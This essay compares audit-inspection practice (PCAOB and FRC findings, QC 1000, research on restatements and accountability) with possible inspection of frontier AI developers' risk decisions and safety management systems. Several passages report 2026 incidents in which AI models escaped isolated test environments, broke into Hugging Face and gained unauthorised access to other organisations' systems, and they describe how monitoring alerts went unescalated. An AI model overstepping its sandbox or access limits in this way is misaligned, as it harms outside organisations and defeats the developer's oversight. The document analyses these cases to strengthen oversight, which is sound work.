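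Doxey and colleagues think such estimates depend too much on their assumptions. They argue that short sellers, whistleblowers, lawyers and new managers would expose widespread misstatement sooner or later. They also point to one study of 6,702 sets of annual filings that the SEC had sent companies questions about, where only 211 related restatements followed. This makes the highest estimates hard to believe for the present day. Restatements still give only a minimum count of wrong opinions, and nobody knows how far the true number exceeds it.

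### How well findings match bad results

Process findings would be of little use if audits with deficiencies were no more likely to miss errors than other audits. Daniel Aobdia tested the connection in a working paper, *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality*, using confidential PCAOB data on 3,997 inspected engagements from the financial years 2003 to 2012. Inspectors issued a Part I finding (now Part I.A) in 27 percent of them.

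Companies later restated 15 percent of the accounts whose audits were deficient and 10 percent of the others. These rates are much higher than the Center's 0.8 percent because Aobdia included clients of smaller audit firms and counted all restatements due to accounting errors or fraud, whether or not the inspection led to them. His percentages give roughly the following numbers for 1,000 inspected audits.

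| Inspectors' verdict | Company later restated | No restatement |
|---|---|---|
| Part I finding | 40 | 230 |
| No Part I finding | 70 | 660 |

Inspectors had found deficiencies in about 36 percent of the audits of accounts that were later restated and 26 percent of the others. After Aobdia controlled for differences such as company size and industry, the probability of a finding was 11 percentage points higher for audits of restated accounts. Inspectors' findings are therefore somewhat correlated with bad outcomes, although part of the correlation may arise because a finding can lead a company to discover and correct an error.

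For any single audit, though, a finding is a poor predictor of whether the company will restate its accounts. Companies never restated their accounts in 85 percent of the cases where inspectors found the audit deficient, and nearly two thirds of restatements were of accounts whose audits had no finding. Some of those audits may have been deficient in areas the inspectors didn't review.

Outcomes are an equally poor guide to the quality of audit work. Aobdia tried to predict findings from restatements and other public signs of poor auditing, such as companies that only just avoided reporting a loss. Together, these measures explained only 6 to 15 percent of the variation in whether an audit received a finding. One likely reason is that a restatement requires both an error in the company's accounts and an auditor's failure to catch it, while a process finding requires only a failure by the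 auditor. Someone who waited for public signs of trouble would therefore overlook most deficient audits.

Those percentages come from the working paper. The published version, *Do Practitioner Assessments Agree with Academic Proxies for Audit Quality?* (Aobdia 2019), compares fifteen academic measures with findings from PCAOB inspections and from audit firms' internal inspections. Only three measures, including restatements, are associated with both sets of findings, while seven are associated with one and five with neither. The link between restatements and deficient work therefore also holds when the firms' own reviewers judge the work.

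The connection is less clear when researchers compare whole firms. Zhang and Gunny, in *PCAOB Inspection Reports and Audit Quality*, found that among firms inspected every three years, those whose reports described serious deficiencies had clients who were more likely to restate their financial statements. The evidence conflicted for firms inspected annually, possibly because inspectors see only a small share of a large firm's audits.

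Poor audit work can also explain particular bad outcomes. In *Why do Auditors Fail to Report Material Weaknesses in Internal Controls?*, Aobdia, Choudhary and Sadka found that auditors often fail to report weak controls at companies that later restate their accounts, in significant part because they never identified the relevant controls to check. An inspector can spot this gap in an audit file before anyone discovers that the accounts are wrong.

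### Experiments on accountability

How inspectors judge people also affects how those people work. Someone who expects blame for a bad result may work differently from someone who has to justify each step.

In *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues (2019) gave 89 audit seniors, who supervise junior staff, a case about a junior auditor called Sam. Sam noticed that a division's revenue had grown by 7 percent even though the division had lost about a fifth of its employees and floor space. Sam investigated and went over budget. Some seniors read that the extra work uncovered a significant misstatement. Others read that the explanation was innocent, as the division had moved some of its operations abroad.

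The seniors rated Sam on a scale from -5 to +5, where 0 meant that Sam had met expectations. Their ratings averaged 3.26 if Sam had found a misstatement and 1.65 if not, although Sam had reacted to the same warning sign in the same way. An earlier experiment had produced almost identical ratings. Adding a note to the budget file explaining why the extra work was necessary made no significant difference. Sam still scored above expectations in both cases, but a junior auditor who saw a colleague rated this way could reasonably conclude that following up a suspicion is rewarded only if it turns out to be right.

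Asking auditors to justify their reasoning may make them more sceptical. *The comparative effect of process and outcome accountability in enhancing professional scepticism* (Kim, Trotman and Fargher, 2015) reports an experiment with novice auditors and audit seniors. They were more sceptical when they expected to justify how they reached a judgment than when they expected to justify the judgment itself. The difference was larger for the novices.

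Research outside auditing suggests that the benefit of holding people accountable for their process rather than their outcomes depends on the task. *The Effects of Process and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Process and Performance* reports three studies in which people made judgments from several pieces of information. Those who had to justify their process did better than those accountable for outcomes on relatively simple tasks, but not on more complex ones, where the meaning of one piece of information depended on the others.

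Accountability for process can also make people follow rules too closely. In *Accountability Systems and Group Norms*, Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017) had people make predictions from cues that were only partly reliable. Participants who had to answer for their process tended to stick to the rules when they should have departed from them, while those who had to answer for results tended to make the opposite mistake. Which mistake was worse depended partly on how good the rules were and how much chance affected the results.

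Holding people accountable for outcomes can help them learn over longer periods. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability in a ten-month tournament. They found that outcome accountability had long-term benefits in an uncertain and changing environment.

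Decisions about new AI models resemble the complex and uncertain tasks more than the simple ones, and the rules for making them are still poor, which is an argument for holding developers accountable for results. But forecasters in a tournament find out within months whether they were right, while a developer may never learn whether a decision was sound or lucky. The experiments also all tested individuals, and an inspected company may respond differently.

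### Whether process findings reward paperwork

Since inspectors mostly read files, a firm can reduce its findings by improving the files without improving the work. An auditor who does a test properly but forgets to record it may also get a finding. PCAOB inspectors guard against such findings by interviewing the audit team and letting the firm produce further documents. It is harder to guard against a firm that records a lot of work of little value.

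The evidence on how this affects auditors is mixed. A survey of auditors by Westermann and colleagues, summarised by IFAC (the International Federation of Accountants), found that PCAOB inspections and reviews of work papers increased auditors' scepticism, while excessive documentation and time-budget pressure reduced it. Inspections that increase scepticism can therefore also reduce it if firms respond by demanding more documentation.

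Teitelbaum suggests separating findings about audit procedures from findings that the audited company misapplied accounting rules. A procedural finding is a process finding, while an accounting finding comes close to an outcome finding because something in the accounts is wrong. She cites research in which annually inspected firms with procedural deficiencies charged higher fees, whereas those with accounting deficiencies charged lower ones. Other research found that clients of smaller firms didn't dismiss their auditors more often over purely procedural deficiencies. In her reading, clients see procedural findings mainly as a cost of compliance.

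Labelling procedural and accounting findings separately would help readers. Clients' reactions are weaker evidence that procedural findings matter less, because the audit mainly serves investors, and a company may not mind a less careful audit. If only accounting findings had consequences, the PCAOB would let off careless auditors whose clients happened to have correct accounts.

The remedy is for inspectors to judge whether the evidence supports the AI developer's decision. Developer A could add hundreds of pages of results to its cyberattack file, all from tests with the safeguards on. That might satisfy an inspector with a checklist, but one who asked what the model could do without the safeguards would see that the file still didn't show this. A good inspector would also accept a short file if it contained that evidence.

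### What a year without incidents proves

The fact that a developer's models haven't caused serious harm proves little, as simple arithmetic shows, though developers may cite it to argue that any gaps in their files can't matter much.

Suppose none of Developer A's 40 risk decisions leads to an incident. Let p be the probability that a decision causes one, and assume that p is the same for every decision and that the decisions are independent. The probability of getting through all 40 without an incident is (1 - p)^40. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance:

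(1 - p)^40 = 0.05, so p = 1 - 0.05^(1/40) ≈ 0.072

A year without incidents is therefore compatible with a risk of about 7 percent per decision, which would give Developer A about three incidents a year on average. To bring the upper bound down to 1 percent, it would need 299 decisions without an incident, or about seven and a half years at the same pace. By then its models would have changed so much that the early decisions would provide little evidence about the current ones.

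Developer A's weak decisions could easily go unnoticed this way. Suppose each of the 4 decisions with inadequate evidence has a 1 in 10 chance of causing an incident, and the other 36 have none. The company would have no incidents in about two years out of three, since 0.9^4 is about 0.66. An inspector who read the 4 files could find the weakness in the first year.

Both assumptions behind the 7 percent figure also favor the developer. Decisions that rely on the same tests or the same team aren't independent. If the 40 decisions formed eight groups of five, and all the decisions in a group succeeded or failed together, the year would provide only eight independent results, and the upper bound would be about 31 percent per group.

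The calculation also assumes that someone notices every incident. If people notice only half of them, the upper bound rises from about 7 to about 14 percent. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) shows that incidents can go unnoticed at a leading developer. In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 past test runs and found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic hadn't known about them, and neither had the two affected organisations it had managed to reach.

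Until that review, Anthropic would have reported no such incidents. But Anthropic and its testing partner hadn't properly checked whether the test environments were cut off from the internet, and an inspector could have found that weakness without waiting for an incident. Anthropic lists more careful checks among the measures that could have prevented the incidents.

Researchers can compare thousands of audited companies, which is why Doxey and colleagues can argue for judging the audit market by its restatements. There are far too few frontier AI developers for a similar comparison. Inspectors can learn more from smaller failures, such as a model that leaves its test environment without doing damage, because these happen more often. Inspectors would need to encourage developers to report these failures, since a low count might otherwise mean only that a company wasn't looking for them.

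### An incident as the start of an inquiry

Anthropic carried out its review because of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which happened after OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment. OpenAI later called the incident a "warning shot" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The bad outcome led OpenAI to look back at how it had tested and monitored its models.

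The inquiry turned up problems an inspector could have found beforehand. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, an OpenAI team noticed in late May that models in testing were reaching the open internet. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, and the on-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. OpenAI also says the leaders who responded to a related security problem in early July didn't know about the models' unauthorised communication, although a team had seen signs of it in May.

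An inspector should be cautious about concluding that the staff on call made a bad decision, because Brazel and colleagues' experiment found that people judge the same conduct differently when they know the outcome. A fair inspector would ask what the staff knew on 27 June, what the company's rules required of them and whether they followed up the alert adequately. The inspector would also look at similar alerts that came to nothing. If staff dismissed those just as quickly, the problem is how the company handles alerts, and this decision was just the one that turned out badly.

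Outsiders examined part of the incident. OpenAI (2026) announced a review with external advisers, overseen by its Safety and Security Committee. Separately, it invited METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says they had access to more than a thousand complete records of what the models did and how they reasoned. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where noted.

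METR studied why the models behaved as they did. OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat were outside the agreed scope, so METR's report can't establish whether the company's controls were adequate or whether the plans will work. METR took no payment, but it depends on developers' cooperation. The researchers say in the report that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some drafting choices, although they stand by their conclusions.

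METR had called for a more regular procedure before it published its findings. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants developers to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. The investigators could run the models, interview staff and analyse training data, and would check whether the company's planned fixes address the causes. Such investigations would let inspectors trace a bad result back to the decisions behind it, but only after something had gone wrong.

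### How to grade and combine the findings

An inspector of AI developers has to decide whether to combine process and outcome findings in one grade. A single grade would be easier for the public to understand, and people reasonably care more about harm than about documentation. But it would let a clean record make up for missing evidence, and the arithmetic of the 40 decisions shows that a clean record is very weak evidence. It would also lower a developer's grade for bad luck.

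The alternative is to grade process and outcome separately. The process grade would depend on what the developer knew or should have found out at the time, how likely the missing evidence was to change the decision, and how much harm a wrong decision could have done. Developer A's missing cyberattack test would get a severe grade even if nobody ever misused the model. The outcome grade would measure the actual harm. The inspector would always investigate the decisions behind a serious incident, but would issue a process finding only if the investigation showed that required work was missing or inadequate. If the developer had done everything the standard required, the inspector would ask whether the standard was too weak.

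Separate grades for process and outcomes fit the audit evidence better, but they would sometimes be hard to defend in public. The inspector might have to give the most severe process grade to a company that had harmed nobody and, in the same year, find no fault with the safety work of a company whose model had done serious damage.

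## Inspecting single decisions and inspecting the management system

When an inspector grades Developer A's cyberattack decision, the grade covers only that file. It doesn't show why the staff skipped the test with the safeguards off, or whether they skipped it for other decisions. To find out, the inspector has to examine the safety management system behind all of Developer A's risk decisions. Audit inspectors have long examined both single engagements and the firm's own quality procedures, but they have focused mostly on engagements. In 2026 the American and British regulators both set out to give the firm's procedures more weight.

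### From a faulty file to its cause

An audit team that relied on a client's sales report without testing whether it was complete may have forgotten the rule. Or the firm's audit manual may never have mentioned such reports, the firm may have assigned too few people, or the partner may have signed the file without reading that part. The file looks the same in every case. Correcting this one audit is enough only if the team forgot, because the other causes would produce the same gap in other audits.

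Investigators use root-cause analysis to try to tell such explanations apart. They start from the deficiency, list its possible causes, and look for evidence that would exist only if a particular cause were real. For example, if the manual caused the deficiency, other teams should have missed the test too.

Suppose an inspector considers a slip by one team and a gap in the manual equally likely explanations for a missed test. Any other team would miss the test 8 times in 10 if the manual has a gap and 1 time in 10 if it doesn't. The inspector then reads two more files from similar audits.

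| Other files with the same gap | Probability that the manual is to blame |
|---|---|
| Both | 98% |
| One | 64% |
| Neither | 5% |

The first figure comes from Bayes' rule: 0.8² / (0.8² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.98. The inputs are invented, but they illustrate that two well-chosen files can nearly settle the question if their results agree, and that a mixed result leaves it open.

The PCAOB staff slides from summer 2026 outline a longer procedure. Inspectors would first identify what failed and whether the fault lay in the design of the firm's system, in how the firm introduced it, or in how its own staff used it. They would then rate the fault's impact on audits and the likelihood that it affects other engagements, and combine the two ratings. A serious fault that is unlikely to spread would rate as moderate, as would a minor fault that is very likely to spread. In the PCAOB staff's example, anything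 moderate or worse counts as a deficiency in the system. Only then would inspectors ask why the fault occurred, why nobody caught it earlier, and whether it is isolated or systemic. This order is awkward because the likelihood that a fault will spread depends on its cause, so inspectors would probably have to revisit the rating once they knew the cause.

Firms carry out root-cause analysis as well. The FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026*, published in July, lists common causes of poor work on individual UK audits, including risk assessments that rely too heavily on the previous year's, auditors who challenge familiar clients too little, and senior reviewers who get involved too late. Firms have responded with handover rules, earlier use of specialists and, in some cases, advice from behavioural psychologists.

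These causes are plausible but very general. Most audit teams probably reuse some of last year's work, including teams that do good audits, so reuse probably doesn't explain why other audits are bad. The PCAOB's new quality control standard therefore suggests that firms also study engagements without deficiencies to find out what those teams did differently.

### Making firms manage their own risks

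A regulator can prescribe the procedures a firm must follow, or prescribe a result and let the firm choose the method. A third approach, management-based regulation, requires each firm to identify its own risks, plan how to control them, carry out the plan and check that it works. For example, many food safety rules require a factory to work out where contamination could enter its production line and put controls there.

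The approach suits industries where firms differ too much to follow one set of procedures and results are too hard to measure to set targets. This is true of audit firms, and even more so of AI developers. The approach also uses the firm's knowledge of its own operations, which is usually greater than the regulator's.

The main weakness of inspecting the management system is that a system can look complete on paper but fail in practice. The firm writes much of the standard inspectors later hold it to, and it can produce excellent documents that hardly affect how anyone works. The FRC warns firms that their system of quality management "should not be viewed as a compliance framework".

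*PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Plans Overhaul of Audit Inspections to Protect Investors* (Ho, 2026) reports how Demetrios Logothetis, the PCAOB's new chairman and a former senior partner at EY, explains Arthur Andersen's failure at Enron. According to Logothetis, Andersen's technical experts told the partner in charge how to treat difficult accounting correctly, but the firm's rules let the partner ignore their advice, and he did. An inspector who checked only that Andersen had such experts would have found no problem, while following one disagreement to its end would have revealed that the experts couldn't block the partner's decision.

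### What QC 1000 requires

QC 1000 is the PCAOB's version of management-based regulation. It replaces standards that the AICPA wrote and the Board adopted as a stopgap in 2003, according to the PCAOB's *What Was Changed?* The new standard is meant to provide reasonable assurance that a firm's people and its audit reports comply with professional and legal requirements.

The PCAOB's *QC 1000, A Firm's System of Quality Control*, as adopted in 2024, starts with quality objectives, such as holding the firm's leaders accountable for quality, including through their pay. Every year the firm identifies what could keep it from meeting each objective and rates each risk as if there were no safeguards against it. It then designs responses that reduce the risk to an appropriately low level. For example, if there is a risk that the firm rewards partners mainly for winning clients, it might cut the pay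 of partners whose audits turn out to be deficient. The standard prescribes some responses, but according to the standard these won't be enough on their own.

The firm must also monitor whether all this works. It has to review at least one completed audit by each partner in a regular cycle, without letting partners predict which audit it will review, which parts of it or when. It can't count the PCAOB's inspections as its own monitoring. When it finds a deficiency in its system, it must analyse the root cause, correct it and test whether the correction worked, and keep trying if it didn't.

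The firm evaluates the whole system once a year and reports the result to the PCAOB on a non-public form. The 2024 text allows three verdicts: effective, effective except for deficiencies that aren't major, and not effective. The standard presumes that a deficiency is major if it concerns the firm's leadership and affects the overall environment, or if it is likely to cause serious faults in a significant part of the firm's audits. The firm's chief executive has to certify the report, so at least one powerful person has a reason to ask whether it is true.

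QC 1000 takes effect on 15 December 2026. The SEC approved the original text in September 2024 for a start in December 2025, and the PCAOB then postponed it by a year. The Board adopted amendments on 9 September 2026, and the SEC approved them on 2 November (Bramwell, 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*). The starting date didn't change (Prickett, 2026, *QC 1000 amendments approved a month before new accounting quality regulation*). The requirements don't apply until then, so nobody yet knows how well the standard works. Of the amendments the PCAOB (2026) lists, these are the most relevant to inspection.

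| Subject | 2024 text | After the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Firms covered | Every registered firm must at least design a system | Only firms with engagements that fall under the standard |
| Outside reviewer | Firms that audit more than 100 issuers need an outsider to examine how they evaluated their own system | No requirement |
| Similar faults in other audits | The firm looks for them after any engagement deficiency | The firm looks for them only if the deficiency left, or could leave, a conclusion wrong or without enough evidence |
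| Evaluation date | 30 September | Chosen by the firm |
| Keeping records | Seven years | Five years |

Firms no longer have to search for similar faults after a minor deficiency, which weakens root-cause analysis. A small omission that recurs in fifty audits can point to a bad manual or poor training, even if it doesn't undermine any of the audit opinions. Firms may still find such patterns through their ordinary monitoring.

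Removing the outside reviewer caused the most argument. Ho reports in *PCAOB scales back quality control standard following audit firm criticism* that members of the PCAOB's Investor Advisory Group wanted to keep the role. Jeffrey Mahoney wrote on their behalf that some form of independent challenge was critical, and argued that the Board had overestimated the cost. He also thought the Board had overlooked a benefit that is growing because private equity investors are buying into audit firms.

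Logothetis replied that the firm would choose, pay and evaluate the reviewer and could remove them, so the reviewer might put keeping the job ahead of challenging the firm. George Botic, another Board member, voted for the amendments but was disappointed that the Board had dropped the role entirely. The Board had considered keeping the requirement for the five firms that audit more than 500 issuers, and Botic doubted that cost was a serious problem for them.

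Logothetis objects to how the reviewer would get the job. His objection could equally support letting someone else make the appointment, though he said this would be hard to arrange in private firms. AI developers face the same difficulty with any outside safety reviewer they select and can dismiss.

### The American plan and the British change

In a May 2026 speech, Logothetis said that reviews of single engagements would serve "as validation, rather than the core emphasis" of PCAOB inspections (quoted in Bramwell 2026, *PCAOB Establishes Inspections Modernization Council*). The council has up to 12 unpaid outside members, such as investors, audit committee members, academics and auditors, and advises the Board on redesigning its inspections.

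The council met in July and August, and the PCAOB published discussion papers from the meetings on 24 August. The papers consist of the staff slides, a sample inspection report, draft guidance on remediation plans and an analysis of past remediation decisions, according to Deloitte's *PCAOB Shares Discussion Materials Related to Inspection Modernization Council's Summer 2026 Meetings* (2026).

Under the approach in the PCAOB slides, inspectors would first rate how risky the audit firm is, based on its clients, its leadership and pay, the results of its own monitoring, and outside signals such as lawsuits and short sellers' reports. They would then use the rating to decide how much to examine.

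| | Lower-risk firm | Higher-risk firm |
|---|---|---|
| Controls in the quality system | A smaller sample of key controls | A larger sample, plus other controls where the firm has particular risks |
| The firm's own tests of its controls | Inspectors may rely on them, but repeat some | Inspectors may not rely on them |
| Basic engagement reviews, firms inspected annually | 10 to 25 | 25 to 60 |
| Basic engagement reviews, other firms | 1 to 5 | 1 to 10 |

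Key controls would probably include those for accepting clients, training, managing workloads and using AI. Inspectors would test how these controls work in practice by reviewing engagements. For instance, if a firm limits how many audits a manager may run at once, inspectors could compare the limit with the staff hours recorded on its audits.

To pursue particular risks and test controls, inspectors would add engagements beyond the 10 to 25. The slides don't include a number for these additions, so the total can't be compared with the 64 reviews at each of the Big Four in 2025. Logothetis said in April that he didn't want to look at fewer audits. The law would require engagement reviews in any case.

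In his June 2026 remarks on the PCAOB's *Supplemental Request for Comment*, he said he hoped to start a pilot in 2027 and apply the new approach fully in 2028. In September he called the change a "proposed strategic goal", and the Board approved its strategic plan for 2026 to 2030 on 19 November, according to the PCAOB's *All Updates and News Releases*.

The FRC has already shifted its emphasis towards firms' quality management systems. It inspects these systems against the UK's quality management standard, reviews individual audits, and assigns supervisors who stay in contact with the firms. It describes the audit reviews as direct evidence that anchors its view of the systems. The number of reviews has fallen only slightly so far, from 120 in 2024-25 to 116 in 2025-26. The FRC will review fewer audits at smaller firms, and it fully inspects the systems of firms outside the largest twelve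 only once every six years.

### Whether a good system produces good audits

The main argument for inspecting systems is that inspectors will never open most audit files. Logothetis argues that faults in individual audits often result from thin staffing, weak training or poor supervision, and that inspecting these areas holds a firm's leaders to account. Firms can also prepare audit files for review, whereas a year of staffing records would be harder to tidy up. Logothetis says that a firm that learns which of its clients are likely to attract inspectors sends "an army of people" to go through those clients' work papers.

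He compares the PCAOB to the Federal Aviation Administration, which he says checks an airline's maintenance records and internal processes rather than picking 30 or 55 planes from its fleet and certifying each flight to its passengers. The comparison overlooks that plane crashes are public and investigators trace their causes, while a wrong audit opinion may never come to light. If the PCAOB read far fewer files, it could lose its best way to discover that a well-designed system wasn't working.

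The FRC's results provide some evidence for both sides. The four largest firms, Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, have generally well-established systems, and at each of them at least 89 percent of the inspected audits needed no more than limited improvements. At BDO, where the FRC reported faults in four areas of the system, the figure was 50 percent for the second year in a row. Good systems and good audits therefore seem to go together, but the comparison covers only a few firms. Inspectors who have just seen poor audits at a firm may also look harder for faults in its system.

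EY fits the pattern less well. It had to correct severe deficiencies in its whistleblowing procedures and in how it applied the rules on rotation, yet its audit results stayed high. Inspectors who only read audit files could easily have missed the whistleblowing problem, which is a reason to inspect the system separately. But the FRC also finds that better systems at the largest firms don't always lead to consistently good audits, and that faults persist in areas that need judgement and robust challenge. For example, a firm with sound procedures for supervising its staff can still have a partner who accepts a client's claims without question.

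Another objection is that inspectors might rely too much on the firm's own evidence. PCAOB staff ask in their slides how far inspectors should rely on a firm's tests of its own controls, and even whether independent testing is necessary. If inspectors accepted those tests without repeating any, they would mostly be checking the firm's records of them. A firm's report on its system can also arrive too late for the current inspection and inform only the next one. A firm that evaluates its system as of 30 September files its report in late November, after the PCAOB's 31 August cut-off.

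Putting more weight on systems could also keep more findings from the public, since most criticisms of a firm's system stay confidential. Some critics already suspect the Board is going easy on the largest firms, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be* (2026) argues.

### Inspecting a developer's safety management system

Outside checks on AI developers have focused on the models. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes security certificates and outside tests of particular capabilities, but finds little evidence that anyone checks the companies' governance as a whole. It proposes internal audit, which is common in listed companies and banks. Internal auditors examine their own company's controls and report directly to the board, so they don't depend on the managers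 whose work they check.

Gomez and colleagues distinguish three levels at which auditors could work. Their ratings are judgements, not measurements.

| Level | What auditors would check | How fast the conclusions go out of date | Cost and disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Dangerous capabilities; whether filters reliably block harmful outputs | Fast | High |
| The technology around it | Access controls, logging, monitoring, incident response | More slowly | Medium |
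| Governance | Board oversight, release approvals, escalation, powers to override | Slowest | Low |

A safety management system covers all three levels. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that a new major model appears about every 110 days, which is an argument for concentrating on governance, where conclusions stay valid longest. But governance is also the level furthest from the danger. An inspector with a small budget who examined only governance would know who approves the tests but not whether the tests are any good. Gomez and colleagues consider combining all three levels the most resilient approach, but also the most expensive.

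They sort the evidence into four kinds. Structural information includes policies and organisation charts, and procedural information includes internal reports and the design of controls. Operational information comes from interviews, incident records and internal test results, and technical information comes from logs, code and the models themselves. Policies and charts mostly describe how the system is supposed to work. An inspector needs the other three kinds of evidence, and some real decisions to compare with the documents, to learn how it works in practice.

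| What the inspector reads | What to look for | A risk decision that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Danger thresholds, and the tests and safeguards each one calls for | A release where the results came close to a threshold |
| Decision records | The evidence, any objections and who gave approval | A release that someone on the safety team opposed |
| Staffing | The number and skills of testers, and who can reassign them | A release with a shortened testing period |
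| Incident logs | Alerts and near misses, and how staff followed them up | The next release after a serious alert |
| Escalation routes | Who can halt a model, and how soon leaders hear of a problem | An alert that staff decided not to pass on |

These decisions all put the system under strain. Inspecting a routine release that everybody supported would reveal little about whether an objection could have stopped it. OpenAI's alert of 27 June 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in, would be a good test of escalation. An inspector could follow it from person to person and see where it stopped.

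At Developer A, the inspector starts from the missing cyberattack test. Suppose the safety framework tells staff to measure a model's "full capability" but doesn't mention switching the safeguards off, and that 2 of the other 3 weak decisions have the same gap. The wording is then the likely cause, and Developer A would have to clarify it, repeat the tests for the models concerned, and show the following year that staff now run them properly.

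The remaining weak decision has another cause. Staff began using a model internally before the security review was complete, because only one employee was qualified to do it. Inspectors could not have learned this from reading the framework.

A careful reader might have noticed the vague wording without opening any decision files, but wouldn't have known whether it mattered, since experienced testers may understand a vague rule correctly. The files show that testers at Developer A misunderstood it.

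If Developer A had internal auditors, they might have found the problem first. A public inspector could then save time by using their work, as PCAOB staff suggest for lower-risk audit firms. The inspector should still repeat some of their tests and check whether managers had fixed problems found earlier. Gomez and colleagues point out that an in-house team exposes fewer secrets than an outside provider but may be less independent. They see advantages in combining outside specialists with an internal head of audit. They also cite an earlier analysis by Schuett, who worried about preserving real independence in fast-moving companies run by their founders.

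### How much weight to give each level

An inspector of AI developers could start with individual decisions and use the patterns among them to judge the management system, or start with the system and examine a few decisions to check it. The PCAOB is moving toward the second approach.

The PCAOB would make this change after more than two decades of reading audit files, at firms that have spent as long building their quality systems. An AI inspector would have no such record. Nobody knows yet which features of a safety management system lead to sound decisions, and inspectors don't yet have grounds to rely on developers' own tests of their controls. They therefore have good reason to begin by inspecting decisions, particularly as each developer makes only a few major releases a year. They could give the system more weight later if developers with well-rated systems turned out to make better-supported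 decisions.

The inspector would still need to spend some time on the system from the start, because the smaller decisions are too numerous to read one by one and faults in whistleblowing or staffing may not appear in any file. However the inspector divides its time, a good rating for the system shouldn't cancel out a finding that a major release had inadequate evidence. Deciding how to divide a small team of experts is harder, because every week they spend re-examining one release leaves less time to find out why the company's alerts fail to reach its leaders.

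## Choosing what to inspect and reading deficiency rates

An inspector with time to review only some of Developer A's 40 risk decisions has to choose which ones. Audit inspectors make the same choice on a much larger scale. In a given year, the PCAOB may review as few as 2 percent of the engagements of the US firms it inspects annually, according to George Mason University's *Peeking behind the PCAOB's curtain* (2025). Inspectors usually find more deficiencies when they choose engagements that seem likely to have problems than when they choose at random. The deficiency rate, the share of inspected engagements where inspectors found a deficiency, therefore depends on how they chose the engagements as well as on how well the auditors worked.

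### Three ways to choose an audit

Under risk-based selection, inspectors pick the audits that seem most likely to contain a serious mistake, or where a mistake would do the most harm. The PCAOB considers a client's industry and size and the firm's earlier results, and according to the Center for Audit Quality, it also considers the inspection history of individual partners. In 2024, for example, PCAOB inspectors favoured companies making acquisitions and technology companies with complicated revenue. This method directs inspectors' limited time to where it may matter most, but they can search only for risks they have already thought of.

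Random selection gives every audit in a defined group a known chance of inspection. It is the only one of these methods that can show how common deficiencies are, because it also includes audits that raised no concern. But most of the selected files will be ordinary, and a small sample will probably miss a rare but serious failure.

Event-triggered selection starts from a warning, such as a restatement, a whistleblower's complaint or the sudden departure of a finance director. Warnings are good leads, but they often come after the damage, and they depend on someone noticing a problem.

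| Method | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-based | How auditors handle the problems inspectors expect | How common deficiencies are; risks nobody has thought of |
| Random | How common deficiencies are across the whole group | Most rare failures, unless the sample is large |
| Event-triggered | What went wrong in a particular case | Anything about audits that set off no alarm |

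The PCAOB mixes these methods. Its *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) covers three years of selections at the firms the PCAOB inspects annually. Inspectors chose about three quarters of the audits based on risk and 16 to 21 percent at random. A "target team", which studies particular topics across firms, chose the rest. In 2024 its topics included biotech start-ups and the first audit after a company changes auditors.

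Random selection came late to PCAOB inspections. Whitehouse (2015) reported that James Doty, then the PCAOB's chairman, asked whether some randomisation would help the Board infer how widespread deficiencies were. The PCAOB still based most of its selections on risk in 2025, according to its May 2026 inspection report on Deloitte (PCAOB, 2026).

### Why a deficiency rate can mislead

Suppose an audit firm does 500 audits a year, 50 of them risky. If 20 of the risky audits and 45 of the other 450 are deficient, the firm's true deficiency rate is 65 out of 500, or 13 percent. Inspectors who review 30 audits, all of them risky, will find a rate of about 40 percent, about three times the true rate.

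The next year, the inspectors review 15 risky audits and 15 ordinary ones and find a deficiency rate of about 25 percent. The firm seems to have improved sharply, although its auditors made as many mistakes as before. A rate from a risk-based sample therefore doesn't describe the whole firm, and changes in that rate don't show a reliable trend unless inspectors choose audits the same way each year.

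Readers could correct for this if risky audits were always worse by the same margin. The PCAOB's own figures show that they aren't.

| How inspectors chose the audit | Any deficiency, 2023 | Part I.A finding, 2023 | Any deficiency, 2024 | Part I.A finding, 2024 (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 67% | 39% | 76% | 19% |
| For its risk | 67% | 40% | 74% | 37% |

In 2023 the audits chosen for their risk were hardly more likely to have a Part I.A finding than those chosen at random. Selecting by risk did little to find worse auditing that year, though it may have led inspectors to clients where bad auditing would do more harm. In 2024 the risk-based selections were about twice as likely as the random ones to have a finding. The random sample suggests that ordinary audits got much better between the two years. The risk-based figures alone would not have shown this, because they changed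 little.

Even the random figures need some caution, because with 80 randomly chosen audits, the 95 percent margin of error around a rate of 19 percent is about 9 points either way. The share of random audits with any deficiency also rose from 67 to 76 percent, so auditors may have made fewer serious mistakes and more minor ones.

The reported rate can also move because inspectors look harder. Liu and Matsuno (2026), in *PCAOB Monitoring and Auditor Effort*, express this in a simple formula:

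r = q × π

Here r is the probability of a reported deficiency, π is the probability that the work is deficient, and q is the probability that inspectors detect and report a deficiency when the work is deficient. If π stays at 30 percent while q rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the reported rate rises from 15 to 24 percent. Liu and Matsuno assume that the PCAOB watches firms with a recent deficiency more closely. If so, a firm with a recent deficiency will have a higher reported rate than an equally careless firm without one. Their paper proposes a study, so it doesn't yet estimate the size of this effect.

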